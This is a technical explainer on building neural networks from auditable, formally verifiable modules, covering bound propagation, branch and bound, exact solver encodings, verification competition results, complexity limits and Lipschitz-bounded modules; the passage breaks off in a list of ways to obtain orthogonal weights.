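# Designing neural architectures whose components can be audited and formally verified

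## Modules, specifications and two ways of checking them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, changes the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Most developers train a network as one piece and study it afterwards. Some researchers instead divide the network into parts before training and specify each part's inputs, outputs and required properties, so that people can inspect the parts one by one and software can prove things about them.

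### What a network computes

The simplest kind is the feed-forward network, a stack of layers in which each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes the work of a layer as

f(Ax + b)

where x is the list of inputs, A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a fixed "activation function". A common choice for f is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that comes out of a layer is the value of one neuron. A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the whole network is its layers applied in sequence.

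Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compute, for each position in a text, a weighted mix of information from other positions. It also has a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. Each block of the transformer takes its input from these numbers and adds its output to them, so later blocks can use it.

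Bollig gives two tiny networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. One of them, which I will call the tidy network, computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it does not, so the sum is the larger of the two inputs. The other, untidy network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and what it computes is much less clear. It seems to compute a slightly inaccurate maximum, returning 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

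### Modules, interfaces and specifications

A module is a part of a network with its own parameters and defined inputs and outputs. An interface is the set of signals that pass between two modules, together with their allowed ranges and intended meanings. A specification is a precise statement of what a module must do for every input in a stated set.

The tidy network has all three. One neuron forms a module that computes the excess of x₁ over x₂, and the other two form a module that passes x₂ through unchanged. The interface with the final addition consists of two signals: the excess, which is never negative, and a copy of x₂. Anyone who accepts a one-line specification for each module can see that the sum must be the maximum without looking at the weights again. The neurons in the untidy network are just as easy to isolate, but one of them computes 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ and has no separate role,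 so there is no basis for specifying what it should compute.

A bank might use a network to decide loan applications from an applicant's age, salary, gender and other attributes, and specify that any two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity must receive the same decision. Bollig turns this requirement into a logical formula that covers every possible pair of applicants in the stated set, including people who have never applied for a loan. A network could satisfy the formula and still make bad loans, or disadvantage women through another feature that correlates with gender.

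Many tasks have no such formula. Nobody knows how to write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and, as Bollig remarks, "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." But people can often write down a property that any good classifier should have, for example that tiny changes to a picture do not change its label. This matters for the choice of modules, because a proof can establish much more about a module whose job can be stated exactly than about one that recognises dogs.

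### Audit and formal verification

An auditor inspects a module, forms an account of what it does, and tests that account by experiment, without proving that it holds for all inputs. For example, an auditor might conclude that a certain neuron detects negation, switch it off, and see whether the output changes as expected. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes this study of a network's internal causes from behavioural analysis, which studies only inputs and outputs. Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a module meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

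The untidy network shows how much the results of auditing and verification can differ. Its errors on the three inputs above are about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.21, so an auditor might report that it returns the larger input to within about 0.2. Now suppose the specification requires the output to lie within 1 of the larger input for every pair of inputs between 0 and 10. Each neuron is either on or off, so the network reduces to a simple linear function in each of a few cases, and a person can find the worst error in each case by hand. The largest is about 0.85, at inputs 10 and 0, so the specification holds for all of the infinitely many pairs it covers. The auditor's figure of 0.2 was too low.

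However, the proof covers only its input set. If both inputs are −5, which is outside that set, all three neurons output zero and the network returns its final bias, 0.07, instead of the correct −5.

Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network satisfies a specification built from linear inequalities. How long this takes on a network with millions of parameters is a separate, hard problem. Audits can address questions that nobody has managed to formalise and uncover behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a verifier checks only the specification it is given.

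Ordinary testing is weaker than either method. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

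### Why programs come apart and trained networks often do not

Software engineers rarely check a large program all at once. Someone writes a sorting function, documents what it accepts and returns, and checks it. Everyone else can then rely on the documentation, as long as they supply the kind of input it describes. If the function changes, its author checks it again, and the rest of the program can usually stay as it is. This works because programmers choose the boundaries between functions partly to allow such checking.

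Alex Flint, who writes on AI safety, describes design as alternating between construction, or putting pieces together until something works, and factorization, or rearranging the result into parts with short descriptions. Flint uses the term "abstraction layer" for a part together with a simple and accurate description of it. A database is one example, because its users think about rows and tables and hardly ever about where the bits are stored in memory.

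Flint contrasts design with search. In search, engineers specify an objective and let an automated process try candidates until one scores well. Training a neural network is a form of search, and Flint describes it as construction without factorization, because a candidate's score does not depend on whether anyone can describe its parts.

This is why layers are a poor substitute for functions in a program. A layer has exact inputs and outputs, and software can prove that inputs within one range lead to outputs within another. But training reduces the error of the whole network, so one task may spread across several layers and one layer may contribute to many tasks. The residual stream in a transformer makes this worse, because a later block can use anything that any earlier block has added to it. Engineers can easily find the boundaries between layers, but they lack a specification for what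 should cross them.

Flint considers a hypothetical network that was trained to sort integers and passes every test. A single mistake in use would kill many people, and there will always be longer lists and larger integers than those tested. Before trusting the network, Flint would want to take it apart and describe in pseudocode what progressively larger pieces of it do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the example is persuasive because of an artificial condition. If the inputs in use matched those in the tests, Shah would choose the network over a human sorter, and would in any case avoid building a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint conceded that the condition was unrealistic but held that advanced systems should satisfy some properties at every step, and that end-to-end tests alone cannot establish them. This reply is persuasive for properties like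 the bank's rule, but less so for something like a system's good intentions, which, as Shah pointed out, are hard to translate into a strict constraint on each output.

Search can also produce modular things. Commenters on Flint's argument pointed to animals, whose organs have recognisable functions even though no one designed them. Flint agreed but replied that modularity is only part of what makes something comprehensible. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and are still working out how they function, because no one supplied a description of the parts.

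### Two routes to a checkable network

One way to get a network with checkable parts is to train it end to end with some pressure towards modularity, then examine the result. Another is to build small modules, understand each one, and assemble them into larger ones.

Daniel Filan leans towards end-to-end training. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan (2020) wants developers to be able to tell, before they deploy a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. Their understanding of the system should be mechanistic, covering the network's internal workings and how they behave on arbitrary inputs. Since trained networks may not be very transparent by default, Filan would ideally regularise them for transparency by adding a training penalty that steers them towards structures people can analyse. Filan hopes this would reduce performance only slightly,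 because many different networks reach roughly the same accuracy and some of them may be understandable.

Shah doubted that inference in the comments below the post, noting that the existence of many professional basketball players does not make short ones easy to find. The two also disagreed about a method by Mike Wu and colleagues, which trains networks so that small decision trees can approximate them. In recognising certain speech sounds, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Filan accepted that the method did not work very well but defended it as a first attempt. Flint objected that the training penalty makes the network's outputs resemble a tree's but leaves its internal structure as obscure as before, which seems to me the more serious criticism.

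Shah and Filan's larger disagreement was about cost. Shah expected the work of understanding a network to grow at least in proportion to its size, and probably faster. In 2020, Shah roughly estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while the research then going into understanding one cost about $2.5 million, 50,000 times as much. Filan agreed that even 100 times the training cost would probably be too high, but expected later efforts to benefit from the findings of the early ones. Filan was also working on ways to make networks modular and to identify their modules, and considered it an open question whether the whole programme was feasible.

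Shah had also used laptops to show how hard mechanistic understanding is, even for a machine that people built to be understood. Another commenter answered that engineers do understand laptops, because they developed them gradually and can break them into components. Shah replied that this described a different plan from the one in Filan's post. A team could come to know its network as a manufacturer knows its laptops if it built small modules, understood them and used them to make bigger ones. Training a network end to end and then looking for modules would be more like examining a laptop that had fallen out of the sky. Shah objected that developing modules one at a time would be much less competitive than end-to-end training. He also sketched a compromise, which was to train a moderately capable network end to end, work out what its modules do, and reuse them when training a more capable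 one.

Filan suggested a step that narrows the gap between the two plans. Once researchers have an account of what a module should do, they can retrain the module to fit that account more closely. Filan hopes that if they retrain the modules independently, the remaining errors will be unrelated and will worsen performance rather than cause a catastrophe. Shah answered that a good account that runs fast enough could replace the module, but guessed that this would work badly because simple accounts of complicated modules tend to leave something out.

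Much of this disagreement is about when the specification is produced. People who build upwards write it before the module exists, then check the module against it. People who train end to end have to infer it from the finished network, which preserves performance but makes checking far more laborious. A designer can also fix the modules and interfaces by hand and then train everything together, but the learned functions may not stay in their assigned modules.

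Flint would rather automate design itself, so that computers produce a system and an accurate description of it together. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether a joint search for a model and a description would achieve this, since the description might have nothing to do with why the model works. Flint agreed that nothing in such a search would distinguish a faithful description from an unfaithful one, and concluded that the system and its description would have to be developed together, piece by piece.

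Architecture search automatically selects a network's structure from a defined set of candidates, called the search space. If the search ranks candidates by accuracy alone, checkable parts will appear only by chance, so engineers who want them must build them into the search space or reward them in the ranking.

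## How a single trained module is verified

After training, a module's parameters stay fixed, so the module is simply a mathematical function f. To verify it, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a property P that every output should have. A verifier then tries to decide whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the field's standard terms for the results. "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" means that none does, which proves the property. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown".

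Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph correctly, the label must stay the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Albarghouthi (2021) writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that this property is popular because it is generic and because neural networks are notoriously fragile. Other properties depend on the task. For example, a network in an aircraft collision-avoidance system should advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left.

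The bank's rule from the previous section needs an extra step, because it compares the decisions for two applicants. An engineer can run two copies of the network side by side and treat both applicants as one longer input. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, could not express this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks, and several uses of one network, in a single specification.

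### Bounds from intervals

A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show how the main methods work:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y ≤ 2. A few trials suggest that the module meets this requirement. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give y = 2, and (0, 1) gives y = 1. A proof has to cover every input in the range.

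The cheapest form of bound propagation uses intervals. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it combines each positive weight with the upper limit of its input and each negative weight with the lower limit. For the lower limit it does the reverse. In the example, the calculation has three steps:

1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
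2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.
3. The sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 4.

The bound y ≤ 4 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. For y to reach 4, both neurons would have to output 2. The first outputs 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1. The interval method allows this impossible case because it treats the neurons as independent, even though they share an input.

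Such losses compound as a network gets deeper. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use intervals instead of tighter bounds for some intermediate layers. The final bounds moved by about 2.5 to 6 in four-layer networks and by at least 750 in a six-layer network.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

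ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the formula becomes ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. This line is exact at both ends of the range and least accurate at z = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0. Substituting it for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound has improved from 4 to 3 because x₂ now cancels out. CROWN, the algorithm behind many current verifiers, applies this idea to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds, until it has bounds on the output that depend only on the original inputs.

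The lower line can be λz for any λ between 0 and 1, since ReLU(z) is never below it. In the example, setting λ = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁ and therefore y ≥ −2, while setting λ = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the best possible lower bound. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts λ separately for each neuron to tighten the final bounds. It cannot improve the upper bound of 3 in this example, because that bound depends only on the upper lines.

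### Splitting into cases

Once it is known whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, the neuron is a linear function and needs no approximation. Branch and bound exploits this by splitting the problem. The two neurons in the example allow four combinations:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

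Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y ≤ 2. The bound is exact, since y equals 2 whenever x₁ is 1.

In practice, a verifier splits one neuron at a time and stops splitting a case once the bounds decide it. Suppose it starts with the first neuron. If that neuron is off, y equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2 whether the second neuron is on or off, so this case needs no further splitting. If the first neuron is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split the second neuron. This gives three final cases instead of four. In a large network, good bounds can remove most of the cases.

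Splitting neurons helps little if the bounds within each case ignore shared inputs. In the case where both neurons are on, plain intervals still give y ≤ 4. A verifier can instead split the input range. If it cuts the range of x₂ into n equal pieces and applies intervals to each, it obtains y ≤ 2 + 2/n. It would need 20 pieces to prove y ≤ 2.1, and no finite number would prove y ≤ 2. Splitting the input range works best for modules with few inputs, such as controllers, and is impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

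The example also shows why the amount of computation depends mainly on unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. A stable neuron needs no split, but each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million cases and 50 can produce more than a quadrillion.

Stability depends on the input region as well as on the weights. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative, so both neurons are always on and y = 2x₁ follows without splitting. A verifier may therefore easily prove that a classifier is robust to tiny changes in an image, but run out of time on slightly larger ones.

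Two modules that compute the same function can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The tidy network in the previous section passes x₂ through unchanged by computing ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which adds two unstable neurons whenever x₂ can have either sign. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built a tool, ReluSplitter, that exploits this kind of redundancy. It converts a network into an equivalent one in which previously stable neurons are unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove.

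### Exact encodings

An engineer can write the whole network as a system of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver, rather than refine approximate bounds. Albarghouthi's textbook calls this the constraint-based approach and contrasts it with abstraction-based methods such as interval bounds.

One option is mixed-integer programming, in which a solver handles linear inequalities and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron receives a switch d, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with an input z between −2 and 2 and an output v, the constraints are

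v ≥ 0

v ≥ z

v ≤ 2d

v ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

If d is 1, the second and fourth constraints force v to equal z. If d is 0, the first and third force v to be zero. A solver that maximises the sum of the two outputs under these constraints finds the exact answer, 2.

If d could be a fraction, adding the last two constraints would give 2v ≤ z + 2, which is the upper line from the linear bounds above. A solver that at first ignores the whole-number requirement therefore starts from the bound of 3 and has to branch on the switches, much like a dedicated verifier.

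The 2s in the constraints come from the bounds on z, so tighter bounds also make the exact problem easier. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a verifier called RefineZono that uses this. It bounds the first layers with mixed-integer programming, the next with linear programming, and the rest with a faster approximation. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier can use all the bounds it has computed in an exact encoding of the whole problem, which makes the method complete.

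SAT and SMT solvers are another option. A SAT solver determines whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, and an SMT solver extends this to formulas that contain arithmetic. For a ReLU network, the true-or-false variables represent whether each neuron is active. The solver tries a combination of these states, then checks whether any input could produce it and violate the specification.

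In the example, the solver looks for an input with y > 2. If the first neuron is off, y is at most 2, so the solver records that this neuron must be on and does not try the off case again. By the same argument, the second neuron must be on. That leaves y = 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2, so the result is UNSAT. The verifier NeuralSAT combines this kind of learning from contradictions with bound propagation. Guy Katz and colleagues published an earlier verifier, Reluplex, in 2017. It adapts the simplex algorithm for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons.

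### What current verifiers can prove

The best evidence of how verifiers perform in practice comes from VNN-COMP, a competition that has compared them every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related problems, normally with a combined time limit of at most six hours. The organisers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost.

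A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for an inconclusive result, and loses 150 points for an incorrect one. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and an extended track otherwise.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million. The properties ranged from the stability of a drone controller to the robustness of image classifiers. Seven tools completed the competition, in this order: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

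The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July. α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), won, as it had every year since 2021. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the regular track. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

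Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 points, and NeuralSAT came fourth with 1,725.5.

The following table compares the winner's results on nine of the regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that may vary | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
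|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | Stability of a drone controller | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice for avoiding collisions | 186 of 186 |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Power-grid limits hold within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Robustness of small image transformers | 123 of 200 |
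| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Robustness of image classifiers | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Robustness of an image classifier | 177 of 200 |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Generated image shows the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Robustness of an image classifier | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. But the rows are not strictly comparable. Some VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the ViT benchmark excludes problems that a simple linear-bound method could solve. The cGAN networks are large, but only five inputs vary, which limits how many cases the verifier has to consider.

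The overall figure of 94% is also somewhat inflated. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose classifiers have just one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without that benchmark, the winner's success rate would be about 91%. Participants also help choose the benchmarks and can tune their tools to them. None of the problems involves checking whether a large, general-purpose model satisfies a broad requirement on everything it might do.

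SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much the more elaborate methods contribute. It first searches for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that brings it closest to violating the property. If it finds none, it applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, about half as many as the winner, but produced only 544 proofs. This suggests that simple methods are good at finding violations, while branch and bound and related techniques account for most of the proofs.

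Verifying ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small collision-avoidance networks, has become much faster. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The tools produced proofs for 139 problems and counterexamples for the other 47.

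One database system in the NN4Sys benchmark originally contained several small networks arranged in a tree, and the output of the first determined which network ran next. The benchmark uses a single, larger network instead because verifiers could not conveniently handle switching between networks. Current tools work best on one self-contained function, so dividing a network into modules helps only if the connections between modules are also easy to analyse.

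Other designers moved parts of the specification into the network. In the ml4acopf benchmark, the first part of each network predicts how a power grid should operate. Extra layers then calculate how much the prediction violates physical and engineering limits, so the verifier only has to check that this number stays small. Engineers can use the same technique for any module whose requirements are easier to compute than to write as simple inequalities.

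### More kinds of specification and larger layers

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, covers an unusually wide range of networks and properties, though it came fifth in the 2026 competition. It represents the possible values in a layer as a star set, which consists of a central point, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far to move in each direction.

In the worked example, the star set's central point is (0, 0) and its directions correspond to x₁ and x₂. After the first layer, the set still encodes that both sums depend on the same x₂, so NNV can split it wherever a neuron changes state and obtain the exact result. As with other exact methods, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

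*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video, to networks that operate on graphs such as power grids, and to uncertainty in a network's own weights. Weight uncertainty matters when engineers store weights with fewer digits to save memory. One test used 100 images of handwritten digits and let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2%, which corresponds to rounding them to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that 69 of the images would keep their correct labels, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The result covers small changes in the stored weights but not the rounding that occurs when a computer calculates with 8-bit numbers.

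NNV3 can also check fairness rules like the bank's. For networks too large to analyze exactly, it has a statistical mode that uses sampling to estimate how likely the outputs are to stay within certain limits. This estimate is not formal verification.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin address a different obstacle, the limited memory of a single GPU. A layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the verifier needs additional memory for its bounds. They tested two ways of dividing this load between two GPUs.

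One of them splits both the weights and the bound calculations. It almost halved peak memory but forced the verifier to use intervals in places, which caused the large losses described earlier. The other stores a share of the weights on each GPU and assembles each layer only when the verifier needs it. It produced exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%. It also worked with branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes for each neuron used the most memory. Extra memory lets a verifier load larger modules but does not reduce the number of cases.

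### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of a similar size. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a verifier can split a ReLU network into a finite number of cases, and the network is linear in each one. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it converts scores into weights with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total. No finite set of cases makes these operations linear, so a verifier has to keep approximating them.

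The competition's ViT benchmark gives a realistic impression of current performance. It uses image transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads, which are only about 60% accurate. The designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. As the table shows, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, and Vibecheck proved 111.

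Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, which would be a remarkable advance if correct. The benchmark is badly suited to confirming this because its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and no tool found a counterexample to the rest in the competition. A tool that returned UNSAT every time would also have received full marks. ACT gave ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks, so its score here needs an independent check.

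Better bounds on softmax are one source of progress. Suppose an attention head has n scores, each within a known interval, and a verifier must find the largest possible softmax-weighted average of some fixed values. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the maximum occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. There are 2ⁿ such combinations, but the best one always sets the scores of the largest values as high as possible and the rest as low as possible. After sorting the values, the verifier can find the dividing point between these two groups by checking a number of candidates proportional to n.

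The paper also proves that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. Any further improvement has to use relationships among the scores, or between the scores and the values they weight, which is the kind of information that intervals lost in the worked example. In tests on small attention models for image recognition, the method proved more properties than earlier softmax bounds and matched or beat branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

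Results for language models are more tentative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related technique to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to test whether its next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method approximates the model's response and widens the result by a safety factor of 2. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some of the certificates were false. The paper justifies the larger factor by the absence of errors in its tests, so the result is strong experimental evidence rather than proof.

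### Theoretical limits

In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known algorithm can always find one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that proving a property holds for every input is correspondingly coNP-complete.

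The standard proof translates logical puzzles into networks. For example, take the condition "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up the outputs of such neurons, one for each condition, and the total is 0 only when every condition holds.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals zero only if x is 0 or 1. Deciding whether both outputs can be zero at once therefore amounts to solving the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

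This construction needs only one hidden layer. *Reachability Is NP-complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, makes a similar point. Very narrow networks are generally no easier to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input and four neurons per layer. The difficulty comes from depth, since each layer can fold its input range in half, and 20 folds produce about a million pieces. With one neuron per layer, however, verification takes polynomial time.

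Limiting a module's inputs makes it easier to verify, but only up to a point. A verifier can enumerate all of a network's linear pieces in time that grows as a power of the network's size, and the exponent depends on the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this simple approach is essentially the best possible, under a common assumption about how hard logical puzzles are to solve. It may therefore be practical to verify a module with five inputs but not one with 500.

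Verification also remains hard when approximate answers are acceptable or the weights change slightly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that even estimating a network's worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard, and extends the hardness results to smooth alternatives to ReLU. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases do not arise only from precisely chosen weights.

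All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every module, but methods may still work on well-chosen ones. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that its designers had built from logical puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

A separate limit applies to methods that approximate each neuron on its own. In the worked example, the upper line (z + 2)/2 is already the tightest straight line for a single neuron, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, it allows both neurons to output 1.5, although their true outputs are 1. Optimisation therefore cannot bring the bound below 3 while the verifier considers the neurons separately. Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier, after the title of a 2019 paper on robustness verification.

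Verifiers can get past the barrier by splitting into cases or by adding constraints that involve several neurons at once, known as cutting planes. The constraint that the two outputs add up to at most 2 would close the gap, but it is also the property the verifier has to prove. Useful cutting planes for larger networks take work to find, and α,β-CROWN derives some of them from contradictions found during branch and bound.

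The last theoretical result is more encouraging for people who can choose a module's structure. According to the universal approximation theorem, a neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The interval universal approximation theorem shows that some such network also has nearly exact interval bounds for every box of inputs within the region. So in principle, even the verification method that needs the least computation is enough for any continuous function, if someone finds the right network.

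One extra neuron achieves this for the input box in the worked example. Let y be the original output and define

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)

This leaves y unchanged when it is at most 2 and caps it at 2 otherwise. The interval bounds on y are 0 and 4, so 2 − y lies between −2 and 2, and both its ReLU and y′ lie between 0 and 2. The simplest method now proves the specification without splitting.

The functions y and y′ are the same on this box only because y never exceeds 2, which required a case-by-case proof. In general, the theorem guarantees that an easily bounded network exists, but constructing one can be as hard as the verification it was meant to avoid. A designer can avoid this problem by building the cap into the module before training. The module then satisfies its specification whatever it learns, although the cap may make it less accurate if the task sometimes requires larger outputs.

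## Module types that are cheap to verify

The cap in the last example guarantees y ≤ 2 whatever the module learns. Other structures guarantee more useful properties in the same way, such as a limited response to small input changes, or an output that never falls when a certain input rises. An engineer can verify these properties by inspecting the module's structure, and they still hold after retraining.

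Some other module types guarantee nothing in advance but are quick to check. A network of logic gates may treat two similar loan applicants differently, but a solver can sometimes determine within seconds whether it does. The engineer has to repeat this check whenever the parameters change.

### Lipschitz-bounded modules

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. L therefore limits how much the module can magnify a change in its input.

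If an engineer knows L for a classifier, one run of the classifier is enough to prove that a prediction is robust. The classifier computes a score for every class and chooses the highest. A change δ to the input changes the scores by a list of numbers d, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. For a given length of d, the gap between two scores shrinks most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount t. In that case ‖d‖ = √2·t and the gap shrinks by 2t, which equals √2·‖d‖. No gap can shrink by more than √2·L·‖δ‖, so the label stays the same as long as

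‖δ‖ < margin/(√2·L)

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

For example, suppose L is 1 and the scores are 3.0, 1.6 and 0.4. The margin is 1.4, so the label cannot change within a distance of 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. If L were 10, the same scores would guarantee only 0.099. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, gives a version of this guarantee for other measures of distance.

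*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee means the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the guaranteed distance. That distance is also only a lower limit on the change needed to alter the prediction, so an image with a small guarantee may still be hard to misclassify.

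An engineer can find L for a module with several layers by multiplying the layers' constants. The constant for ReLU is 1, and the constant for a table of weights is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. In the two-neuron module from the previous section, each layer of weights stretches its input by a factor of at most √2, so L is at most 2. The output is 0 at (0, 0), and every input in the box is within √2 of that point, so y ≤ 2√2 (about 2.83). This bound is tighter than the 4 from intervals and the 3 from linear bounds.

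The result is this good because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Ordinary training rarely produces such layers. Without them, the product of the layers' maximum stretches can be too high, because there may be no single change that every layer stretches by its maximum. Ten layers that can each double some change would give L = 1,024, even if no single change is doubled ten times.

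Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- **A training penalty** pushes the weights towards orthogonality. In practice they come close without reaching it, so the penalty alone does not give a strict guarantee.
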